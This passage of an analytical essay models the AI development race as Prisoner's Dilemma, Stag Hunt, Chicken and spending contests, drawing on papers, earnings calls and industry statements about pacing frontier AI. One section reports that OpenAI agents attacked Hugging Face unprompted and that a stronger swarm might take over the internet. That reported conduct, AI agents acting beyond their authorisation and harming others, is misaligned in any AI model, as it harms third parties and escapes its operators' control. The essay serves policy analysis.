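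In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play. The United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round of Root's Prisoner's Dilemma they end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds repeated play, "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and preemptive strikes, and finds that each strengthens the incentive to compete. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology, and it then takes the form of nonproliferation.

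The two papers disagree less than they seem to. The threat of retaliation deters an attack only if the victim could still retaliate, and a decisive weapon or a successful first strike might prevent that. Abraham and colleagues give neither country such a weapon.

### Why cloud companies keep building

Companies can hold each other back more mildly by buying up scarce land, power and equipment. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, a 2024 essay by the investor David Cahn about capital spending on AI, includes this tactic in its argument.

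Cahn imagines a company that is the only one in AI and knows that the technology will be as important as the internet. It would take its time, waiting for revenue, seeing how new cooling systems performed, building new power plants in the right places and putting its data centres near fibre-optic cables. Real companies hurry because they have rivals. When Microsoft builds more, Amazon has a reason to build more, and if one of them passes up land or power, another will take it. Smaller companies are under even more pressure, since they may never get another chance.

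The thought experiment usefully separates competition from enthusiasm about AI. A very enthusiastic monopolist would still build slowly, so enthusiasm alone can't explain the rush. But the thought experiment shows only that companies build more when their rivals build, which they would also do in a Stag Hunt. For the race to be a Prisoner's Dilemma, they must also want to build when their rivals hold back.

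*从“囚徒困境”到“反身性”* ("From 'Prisoner's Dilemma' to 'reflexivity'", 龙, October 2026) summarises a report by the investment firm Cornell Capital Group, which argues that each company invests heavily in AI whatever it expects its rivals to do. A company that bets heavily while its rivals do not can dominate the market, and one that holds back while they bet heavily may not survive. When they all invest, they create too much capacity and drive down their own returns.

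Executives have often defended their spending in similar terms. On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (July 2024), an analyst asked whether the industry might soon have too much capacity. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He reasoned that data centres last a long time and that Alphabet could use any surplus elsewhere in its business.

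Mark Zuckerberg gave a fuller version of this reasoning on an October 2025 earnings call (Meta, 2025). If superintelligence comes early, he said, the company will have the capacity ready. If it comes late, Meta can use the extra computing power in its existing business, and in the worst case it can build more slowly while it grows into what it has. "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting," Zuckerberg said on the same call, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025).

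Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders in an April 2026 letter that the company was not spending about $200 billion that year "on a hunch". He pointed to commitments that customers had already made (Quartz, 2026). But he also described a competitive aim, writing that Amazon is "investing to be the meaningful leader" (Converge Digest). In an October 2026 interview, Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, argued for building early because "by the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*).

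These statements support the Prisoner's Dilemma's claim that falling behind is worse than overbuilding, but not its claim that the companies would all be better off if they all spent less. Porat rejected the second claim when asked about a forecast that the boom would end in "massive capital destruction". She said that Alphabet can't meet the demand it already has, so it makes no sense to say that it can't earn a return. If she is right, the companies are in a Deadlock, in which each prefers the race to joint restraint. But executives who are spending their shareholders' money have a strong reason to say that the spending will earn a return.

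Cahn has an interest too, because Sequoia invests in start-ups, which he expects to benefit when cloud companies overbuild and computing becomes cheap. Cheap computing also makes the commercial dilemma less clearly a problem for society than the one in the RAND model. Customers gain from spending the companies might regret, and an agreement among the companies to build less would look much like a cartel.

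### When matching costs more than conceding

If the commercial argument is right, no company will choose to leave the race, and together the companies will spend more than they can earn back. *Hyperscalers won't stop spending until shareholders make them* (Hoffman, 2026) makes nearly the same prediction about hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres.

The argument fails if matching a rival's spending loses more than conceding to it. Suppose that extra capacity costs K and that, if both companies build, each can recover only a share r of the cost. Falling behind a rival that builds costs M. Matching the rival is then the better reply when

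(1 − r) × K < M.

With K = 100 and M = 60, a company should match its rival if it can recover more than 40 per cent of its spending. If it can recover less, it should concede, and the game is Chicken as long as building alone would be profitable.

Pichai and Zuckerberg were in effect arguing that r is high. That is plausible for a company that overestimates its own needs while others are short of capacity, because it can use the surplus or rent it out. It is less plausible if every company has overbuilt, since all of them would be trying to rent out their surplus at once. The relevant value of r here is its value when the rival has built too.

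Equipment also ages, and Cahn reports an industry view that no company will train a leading model in the same data centre twice because the chips will be out of date by then. Cornell Capital's report cites the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, after which less than 5 per cent of the newly laid optical fibre was in use by 2002. The fibre later proved useful, but mostly to companies that had not paid for it.

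Lower prices alone might not bring in enough new customers to fill the surplus. A 10 per cent fall in the cost of a task increases use by only about 3 per cent, according to Anthropic data that the investor Citrini cites in the article by 龙. If prices fell by that much and nothing else changed, revenue would fall by about 7 per cent. But models are also improving, which attracts customers at any given price. Lake reports that Google Cloud's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 82 per cent higher than a year earlier, and that its operating profit had more than tripled.

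The companies' finances are nevertheless under strain. Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was 121 per cent of its operating cash flow, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. The company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Its shares fell 13 per cent after it published the results, but Subhani (2026), in *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*, still thinks the large technology companies are unlikely to give up.

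Alphabet still made a profit, and the money it spent bought assets that it expects to use for years, so its negative cash flow doesn't show that matching its rivals is a mistake. The fall in its share price doesn't show that either, because nobody knows how far the shares would have fallen if Alphabet had announced that it was conceding to Microsoft and Amazon.

A calculation by the analyst Amin Mrini, which 龙 also reports, has a similar limitation. For the industry to earn a 15 per cent pre-tax return on its planned investment, revenue from AI computing would have to rise from about $211 billion to $2.9 trillion by 2030, or about 68 per cent a year for five years. If revenue falls short, the industry as a whole will have overspent, as the Prisoner's Dilemma predicts. But the calculation does not show how much of its own loss a single company would avoid by conceding, or how much business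 it would lose to its rivals, and a company needs to know both to decide whether to concede.

The answer probably differs between companies. Alphabet has a large search and advertising business to protect, so its M is high, and it can use spare capacity in that business, so its r is high too. Oracle depends more on renting out computing power. In the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, it spent 174 per cent of its operating cash flow on capital investment, and its shares had lost 36 per cent of their value by the time 龙 wrote in October. The same race could be a Prisoner's Dilemma for Alphabet and much closer to Chicken for Oracle.

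Outside finance complicates the prediction that no company will leave the race. Citrini argues that for the first three years of the boom, the large companies funded most of their spending with their own cash, so they could carry on whatever investors thought. Almost every additional dollar now comes from selling shares or borrowing. Investors can therefore stop a company that would never stop on its own, and their interests differ from the company's. A fund that owns shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon gains little when one of them takes business from another, but it pays for the excess capacity of all three.

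It would count against the Prisoner's Dilemma if a company that still had access to money cut back because its rival was building, while the rival carried on. An industry-wide slowdown would not refute it, since all the companies might cut back together if demand was weaker than expected or lenders lost confidence.

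## The case for a coordination problem: stopping if the rival stops

In August 2026 a philosophy teacher argued on an online forum that the AI race is a Prisoner's Dilemma only while the danger is small. Above a certain level of danger, it becomes a Stag Hunt, in which each side wants to stop if the other stops. The researcher Katja Grace had made similar arguments in several earlier posts. If they are right, each side will keep an agreement without being forced to, as long as it is confident that the other will too.

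### How dangerous the technology must be

In the forum argument, two sides each choose whether to pause or to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If neither builds, both get 0. A side that builds has a probability p of losing control of its system, in which case both sides are doomed and each loses D. Otherwise the builder wins W and the other side loses L. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first system matters, because it could defeat or prevent any later one.

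| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Side pauses** | 0 | −(1 − p)L − pD |
| **Side builds** | (1 − p)W − pD | (1 − p)(W − L)/2 − pD |

If the rival pauses, pausing is the better reply when pD is greater than (1 − p)W, which gives

p > W/(W + D).

The threshold is 50 per cent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

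If the rival builds, pD appears in both payoffs and cancels out. Building is then better by (1 − p)(W + L)/2, which is positive unless doom is certain. The game is never Chicken because, as in the RAND model, a second racer adds no danger.

With W = 10, L = 5 and D = 90, the game changes twice as the danger rises.

| Chance of doom | Both pause | Build alone | Pause alone | Both build | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
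| 1% | 0 | 9.0 | −5.9 | 1.6 | Deadlock |
| 5% | 0 | 5.0 | −9.3 | −2.1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 20% | 0 | −10.0 | −22.0 | −16.0 | Stag Hunt |

The threshold does not depend on L, so fear of the other side winning, however great, cannot by itself turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The size of L does affect how much the two sides must trust each other. When p is 20 per cent and L is 5, a side loses 10 by building if its rival pauses and gains 6 by building if its rival builds. It should therefore pause if it thinks its rival is at least 6/16, or 38 per cent, likely to pause. If L is 50, it needs to be 71 per cent sure. Lower danger also raises the trust required. When p is 11 per cent, just above the threshold, a side needs to be 87 per cent sure even if L is 5. Such a race is a Stag Hunt, but two fairly trusting rivals might still both build.

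People will also disagree about W and D. In the forum argument, doom is far worse than winning is good, which seems reasonable for a government or for humanity. But an executive who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing may value winning much more, which could put that person's threshold close to 50 per cent.

### If the second racer adds danger

The assumption that only the winner's system can cause doom does most of the work. Suppose instead that each side's system fails independently with probability p, and that if only the loser's system fails, it still causes doom with probability k. Building is then the better reply to a rival that builds only when

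k × p < (W + L)/(2D + W − L).

In the example, the right side is 15/185, or 8.1 per cent. If k is one half, the race is a Stag Hunt when p is between 10 and 16 per cent. Above 16 per cent it is Harmony, because each side would pause even if the other did not. If k is 1, so that any failed system is fatal, the race is never a Stag Hunt. It is Chicken when p is between 8.1 and 10 per cent, and Harmony above 10 per cent.

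Whether a dangerous race is a coordination problem therefore depends on whether the leader could contain the loser's system.

### Two firms that can stop for good

The forum game has a single move, but real developers decide month after month whether to continue, and can watch what their rivals do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this as a race between two firms. Each firm's technology advances at a constant speed until the firm stops, after which it cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall as its rival's improves.

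As long as either firm continues developing AI, a disaster may permanently wipe out both firms' profits. The hazard, or the chance of disaster per unit of time, depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard disappears and they keep earning profits from what they have already built.

A firm that continues for another month raises its profits but risks losing them all. If the extra technology would raise profits by 5 per cent and the chance of disaster that month is 3 per cent, the firm should continue. It should stop when the risk exceeds the percentage growth in profits.

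This rule gives a lower and an upper bound on how far the leading firm goes. The lower bound is where a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival never advanced beyond its starting point. The upper bound is where a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and believed that the rival's technology would not advance any further. That is the most optimistic belief the firm could hold about the profits from pulling ahead, so if it would stop even then, going further cannot be worthwhile.

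In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms compete for shares of a prize. With one set of their numbers, a firm level with its rival increases its profits at a rate of 0.8 by continuing. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.4 per unit of time, so it reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 units, which is the upper bound. The monopolist would stop after 1.9 units.

With these numbers, the two firms stop together at the upper bound in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate. By then, they have taken a cumulative 78 per cent risk of disaster, compared with 44 per cent for the monopolist, so they stop soon enough if judged only by their own profits. If market share depended more steeply on who was ahead, they would stop at different times, both before the upper bound.

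### Why they stop when each can see the other

At the upper bound, each firm wants the other to stop too. If the firms can see each other's decisions immediately, backward induction (working out the last decision first, then the earlier ones) solves the problem.

Suppose that one firm has stopped at the upper bound and the other is still going. The remaining firm now has a frozen rival, so it prefers to stop too. The first firm could foresee this, so it knew that stopping would end the race and the danger while losing it almost no ground. Each firm therefore prefers stopping to continuing, and neither goes past the bound. The argument works for any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows that the rest will see it stop and face the same choice with one fewer competitor.

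The firms do not need a treaty or a threat of punishment, but each must know that the other is rational, assesses the danger in the same way, and will notice immediately whether its rival has stopped.

### Waiting to stop second

Fudenberg and Koh next assume that when one firm stops, the other learns of it only after a random delay. During the delay, the other firm keeps improving its technology, which reduces the profits of the firm that stopped, and a disaster can still happen.

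They work through an example in which disaster arrives after one unit of time, on average, if the race goes on. Relative to a firm's current profits, racing forever is worth 1.18, stopping together is worth 10, and stopping alone without ever being noticed is worth 0.74. A firm gains by stopping first if its rival takes less than 15 units, on average, to notice. With a delay that long, the rival has only a 1 in 16 chance of noticing before disaster, but the firm should take that chance because stopping together is worth so much more than racing.

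If news travels more slowly than this, racing forever becomes an equilibrium that makes disaster certain, although there are still other equilibria in which both firms stop.

If news travels faster, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of the example, but each would still rather stop second, because a firm that waits until it sees its rival stop gains a technological lead in the meantime. The firms are therefore in a war of attrition, though a short one when detection is quick. In the example, the lead gained by outlasting the rival is then worth about as much as both firms lose by racing on for one average detection delay. The firms go past the upper bound by a distance that shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

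### Three zones of trust

So far, each firm has known that its rival would respond sensibly. In the last part of the model, each firm thinks there is some chance that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival a "crazy type", but a firm that sincerely believed the danger was negligible would behave the same way.

Rational firms can now coordinate by both stopping at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. An agreed moment gives each firm a new temptation to keep going until it learns that its rival has stopped. For the same example, the formulas in *Racing to Ruin* give the following zones, depending on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational.

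| Average delay in detection | Every equilibrium races forever | Racing and stopping are both equilibria | Racing forever is not an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | below 9% | 9–17% | above 17% |
| 1.25 units | below 11% | 11–13% | above 13% |
| 0.5 units | below 8% | none | above 8% |

When trust is low, a firm that stops will probably be ignored, so no firm stops. At medium trust, both firms will stop at an agreed moment if each expects the other to, but neither will stop first. At high trust, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival seems too likely to hold out.

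Detecting a rival's stop faster can make the outcome worse before it makes it better. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3 per cent chance that its rival is rational. If detection takes more than about 2.3 units, the two firms can agree to stop together, because waiting for confirmation that the other has stopped would be too dangerous. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, each firm would rather wait for confirmation, so the agreement fails and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than 0.56 units, a firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow in time.

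These percentages are low because disaster is close in the example and a joint stop is worth over eight times as much as racing. With a smaller danger, firms would need more trust. Even high trust does not make the world safe. If each firm has a 50 per cent chance of being rational and detection takes 2 units, two rational firms will race forever at most 4 per cent of the time. But there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one firm is not rational and will race until disaster strikes.

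### Slowing down instead of stopping

AI companies usually talk about slowing down for a while rather than stopping for good. In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms pause and resume whenever they like. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than a racing firm's technology. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, so a firm runs no risk if it moves at the speed of safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

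Write g for the speed of safety research as a share of racing speed, α for the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β for the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If both firms pace instead of racing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), because it also suffers less from its rival's progress. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up (1 − g)α. Comparing these two costs with the hazard gives three cases:

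- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- If it is between the two costs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

(Where the hazard grows as firms get further ahead of safety, the comparison uses a constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A much smaller danger is then enough to make firms slow down, because they give up less by waiting for the safety work.

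In the pacing equilibrium, when one firm is ahead, the leader slows down and lets the follower race until it catches up. Only then do both firms pace. A leader therefore can't use this equilibrium to get everyone to slow down immediately while preserving the current ranking.

Companies also have internal models that outsiders have not seen. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which a firm that cheats can build a lead. With the first set of numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing can be sustained if the lag is no longer than 0.61 units of time, about half the average time until disaster. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to 0.09 units. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the danger is barely large enough to justify cooperation.

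In this model a shorter lag never makes pacing harder, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* quicker detection sometimes prevents a joint stop. The results differ because firms in *Racing to Ruin* doubt that their rivals will ever stop, and firms in this model do not.

### When firms know how close the race is

Firms that can see whether a rival has slowed down will often also learn how good its technology is, and that may be dangerous. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager, 2024) describes competitors who must divide their resources between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. An earlier draft of this study, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), compares races in which competitors know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's.

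Public knowledge of how far apart competitors are leads them to take more care when the gap is large, because they have less reason to compete hard, and to cut corners to get ahead when the gap is small.

Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. In an earlier model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed that the best performer always wins, however small the lead, and found that public knowledge could make the race more dangerous. Emery and colleagues show that this holds only when races are highly decisive. When luck matters more, public knowledge usually makes the race safer, because most competitors respond to the lower return on cutting corners by investing more in safety.

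They also allow for the loser causing part of the danger. The larger the loser's share, the more dangerous the race becomes, because losers tend to be the less capable competitors, who cut more corners, and because each competitor has less reason to be careful if the other's carelessness could cause the disaster anyway. This qualifies the earlier result that a firm may have reason to yield rather than add a second risk. If that firm stays in the race, it may take less care than it would if only the winner were dangerous.

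Outside evaluators could partly separate the two kinds of information by confirming that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without publishing how good its unreleased models are. This would help most in a close and decisive race, where knowing the exact gap between companies does the most harm.

### What the companies have said

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and conclude from it that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do too.

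The exchange is weaker evidence for a Stag Hunt than it looks, because players in a Prisoner's Dilemma also prefer a joint pause to a joint race and would advocate one. The two games differ in whether a company would stay paused once its rivals had stopped and it could take the whole prize. Amodei's concern about enforcement fits the Prisoner's Dilemma at least as well, since in a Stag Hunt each company would only need to know what the others were doing.

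In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. This is a coordination argument, because knowing that everyone else is worried can change a player's best choice in a Stag Hunt but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. However, the signatories do not decide how fast their companies move.

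The first detailed proposal from a chief executive came in September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

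Amodei said he changed course because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed his call for a slowdown (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*).

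Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, letting evaluators in, and left limits on speed for everyone to adopt together. A company in a Stag Hunt would do this if it wanted to reassure its rivals before slowing down. A company in a Prisoner's Dilemma might do the same, since letting evaluators in would hurt it much less than falling behind.

### What they have done

OpenAI paused part of its development after its agents compromised Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. It did not wait for its rivals to pause too. This suggests that a company will hold back alone when its own systems have just proved dangerous, as in the game of Harmony. But the pause was partial, and OpenAI soon released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a generational leap. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote days later that no laboratory had solved alignment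 and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

At the end of September, six companies and President Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may make the companies easier to observe, which would help them coordinate later, but they did not use it to slow down.

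In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) moved from voluntary steps to legislation. The proposed law would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. Amodei now described a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the technology can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever no longer believed AI could be built safely.

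That differs from the preference he expressed in Davos, but the question there assumed that every competitor would stop, and Amodei does not expect China to. His promise to stop if safety proved impossible is more surprising, because in the forum game a side stops alone only when doom is certain. If Amodei means that he would stop at a lower risk, Anthropic values something outside the model or thinks that its withdrawal would make the world safer.

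Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposal has been received coolly outside Anthropic. Nobody has yet observed the decisive case, in which one leading developer verifiably slows down and the others choose whether to follow.

### Who would enforce it

The simplest objection to all these plans is that companies would break them. The White House accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Axios quotes New York state assembly member Alex Bores, who accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

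If the race is a Stag Hunt, a voluntary plan can hold without courts or fines. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh show that a grim trigger, the threat of permanent retaliation, can hold both firms to a safe pace. This works if each firm does at least as well when both keep that pace as when both race, and if cheating is detected soon enough. Embedded evaluators are meant to detect it. Lobbying against compulsory audits therefore damages the voluntary plan as well as the legal one, because it keeps companies uncertain about each other.

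The reply is less convincing if the companies disagree about the danger. A company that puts the chance of doom at 2 per cent may be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, or even a Deadlock, while its rival, which puts the chance at 20 per cent, is in a Stag Hunt. Better information about each other's speed would not help, since the second company would only learn that the first intends to race. A legal limit would restrain the first company, which would race even if it trusted its rival to stop.

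Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wants to slow. An agreed limit on everyone's speed could protect Anthropic's lead. Amodei's proposals answer part of the objection, because his evaluators would come from outside the companies and his November plan would put the limits into law. It would still matter who wrote the law and whether it let smaller companies catch up.

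### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

An agreement to slow down might break antitrust law because it could look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges in the September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Companies could coordinate without an explicit agreement if each announced its own policy and responded to what the others did. The equilibria in both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers work this way, and US antitrust law mainly targets agreements rather than parallel decisions. But a company that discussed its release dates with rivals would take a considerable legal risk, and without such discussions companies would find it hard to agree on what counts as a safe pace. A law that imposed the same limit on all of them would remove both problems.

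Both models count only the firms' profits and leave out customers and the wider public, who would gain most from avoiding a disaster. If firms took the public's losses into account, pacing would be easier to sustain. A regulator would have to check that firms were slowing down where the danger was and not also using the agreement to keep prices high.

### If a foreign rival keeps racing

In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios, adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Anthropic, which has a similar worry, argued in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI, and that the United States should not make it easier for China's Communist Party to catch up.

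Bessent's reason is one a player in a Stag Hunt would give. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, America would race even if China paused, so what it expected China to do wouldn't matter. If Chinese officials reason the same way about America, both countries will race because each expects the other to, although both might prefer to stop. The worse it would be to lose the race, the harder it is for both to stop, because each needs more confidence that the other will stop too.

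Amodei would handle the problem by treating China separately. American companies would slow their race with each other while export controls on chips held Chinese developers back, and the two governments would pursue whatever safety cooperation they could verify. The November essay welcomes the hotline the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. The plan gives the companies time only as long as the American lead lasts. It also calls for China to cooperate with a country that is trying to keep it behind, which gives Chinese developers a reason to keep racing until they catch up.

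## The case for a contest of spending and endurance

Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt all give a developer two options. Real developers decide how many billions to spend and, every few months, whether to keep spending. Some analysts therefore use models in which competitors choose how much to spend or how long to keep competing. These models, in which the losses are commercial, can predict how much the rivals will spend in total, how long the contest will last and who will give up first.

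In a war of attrition, the last firm to stop paying wins the prize. In an all-pay auction, each firm commits a sum, and the firm that commits the most wins. In a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, spending works like buying lottery tickets, so the firm that spends more has a better chance of winning but can still lose.

### Waiting for the rival to leave

A war of attrition is roughly a game of Chicken that goes on until somebody swerves. Fudenberg and Koh trace the continuous-time version to 1974 work by the biologist John Maynard Smith.

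Suppose two firms are competing for a prize worth V. Staying in costs each firm k per month, and a firm that quits gets nothing. A firm that stays a little longer pays its running cost and wins V if its rival quits in that time. It is indifferent between staying and quitting when its rival's monthly rate of quitting, multiplied by V, equals k. In the mixed equilibrium, each firm therefore quits at a rate of k/V per month.

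With a prize of V = 100 and monthly spending of k = 5 per firm, each firm quits at a rate of 5 per cent a month. The contest ends when either firm quits, so it ends at a rate of 10 per cent a month and lasts ten months on average. Each firm spends 50 on average, so their combined spending equals the prize on average. The same result holds for any V and k, because the contest lasts V/(2k) months on average and the two firms together spend 2k per month. Each firm has an even chance of winning 100 and spends 50 on average, so its expected profit is zero.

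Some contests last much longer than the average. The chance that both firms are still competing after t months is e^(−2kt/V). In 37 per cent of cases the contest lasts more than ten months, and the two firms together spend more than the prize is worth. In 14 per cent it lasts more than twenty months, and even the winner loses money. Staying in is as rational in month twenty as in the first month, because the money already spent is gone and another month still costs 5 for about a one in twenty chance of winning 100.

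Higher running costs shorten the contest but don't reduce the firms' total spending. If k doubles to 10, the firms quit at twice the rate, so the contest lasts five months on average and their average combined spending is still 100.

The game also has equilibria without waste, in which one firm would stay as long as necessary and the other leaves at once. As in the one-shot entry game, the symmetric model does not determine which firm stays.

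### Committing the money in advance

Because developers order capacity well in advance, an all-pay auction may describe their contest better than a war of attrition. In an all-pay auction, each firm chooses its total spending without seeing its rival's. The winner pays its full bid however small the rival's turns out to be, while in a war of attrition it would stop paying when the rival left.

No pair of fixed bids can be an equilibrium. If one firm bid 40, the other would either bid slightly more or bid nothing, and the first firm would then want to change its bid. In equilibrium, when both firms value the prize at V, each picks a bid at random between 0 and V, with every amount equally likely. A bid of x wins with probability x/V and earns an average of V × x/V − x = 0, so no bid does better than any other. The average bid is V/2, so together the two firms again spend the full value of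 the prize on average.

Now suppose the prize is worth 100 to the stronger firm and 60 to the weaker one. The weaker firm will never bid more than 60, so the stronger firm has no reason to bid more than that. In equilibrium, the stronger firm bids at random between 0 and 60. The weaker firm stays out 40 per cent of the time and otherwise bids at random over the same range. The stronger firm wins 70 per cent of the time and spends 30 on average, so its average gain is 40, the difference between the two valuations. The weaker firm's average gain is zero. Average total spending falls from 100 to 48.

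A firm with higher costs is in the same position as one that values the prize less. If each unit of computing power costs a firm twice as much as it costs its rival, that firm will bid as if the prize were worth half as much.

### Buying a better chance

In both models, the firm that spends or endures slightly more always wins. Research is less predictable, since a lab with fewer chips may have the better idea. In a Tullock contest, which allows for this uncertainty, a firm that spends x out of a total of X wins with probability x/X, so its expected profit from a prize worth V is V × x/X − x.

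With n equal firms, each spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend (n − 1)/n of the prize. Here are the results for a prize of 100.

| Firms | Each spends | Total spending | Each firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Luck makes the contest less wasteful because outspending a rival by a dollar no longer guarantees a win. It also keeps more firms in the race. Each firm's expected profit is V/n², before any entry cost. If entry cost 5, four firms could take part profitably, since each would earn 6.25 before that cost, but five could not.

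The three models differ most when the firms are unequal. The last two columns of the table below again use valuations of 100 and 60, with equal running costs in the war of attrition.

| Model | Total spending, equal firms | Each firm's profit, equal firms | Stronger firm wins | Total spending, unequal firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War of attrition (mixed equilibrium) | 100 | 0 | 37.5% | 75 |
| All-pay auction | 100 | 0 | 70% | 48 |
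| Tullock contest | 50 | 25 | 62.5% | 37.5 |

In the Tullock contest, the weaker firm always enters. It spends 14 for a 37.5 per cent chance of a prize worth 60 to it, and expects a profit of about 8. So a developer that keeps competing when it is clearly behind is not necessarily making a mistake.

### What keeps a firm in the race

In the war of attrition shown in the table, the firm that values the prize less usually wins, for the same reason that the firm with more to lose stayed in more often in the one-shot entry game. This result is hard to believe as a forecast, and it no longer holds if each firm knows its own valuation but not the other's.

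Suppose each valuation could be anything from 0 to 100, with equal probability. A firm that values the prize at v then stays until it has spent

100 × ln[100/(100 − v)] − v.

A firm that values the prize at 50 gives up after spending 19, one that values it at 80 after spending 81, and one that values it at 90 after spending 140. The firm that values the prize more always wins. Together the two firms spend 33 on average, half of what the prize is worth to the average winner. The firms that value the prize most are willing to spend more than it is worth to them because they decide one month at a time, each time hoping that the rival is about to leave. With each month the rival stays, they learn that it is more determined than they had thought.

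As in Chicken, a firm has less reason to leave if it must pay for its computing contracts even after leaving. If those contracts account for 4 of the 5 that each developer pays a month, staying adds only 1 a month to its costs. Each firm then quits at a rate of 1 per cent a month, and the contest lasts fifty months on average instead of ten.

A firm that can sell its data centres and chips has less reason to stay. If it would recover S by leaving and have V in total by winning, the rate of quitting is k/(V − S). With S = 20, the rate rises from 5 per cent to 6.25 per cent. Chips also lose value while the firm waits. If S falls by 1 a month, waiting effectively costs 6 a month, and the rate rises to 7.5 per cent.

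Cash reserves can decide the contest before it starts. Suppose firm A can pay for thirty months and firm B for twenty, and both know it. B must leave after month twenty, so A would certainly pay for that month in order to win. B therefore has no reason to pay for month twenty. The same reasoning applies to month nineteen and every month before it, so in theory B leaves at once, even if its reserves are only slightly smaller than A's.

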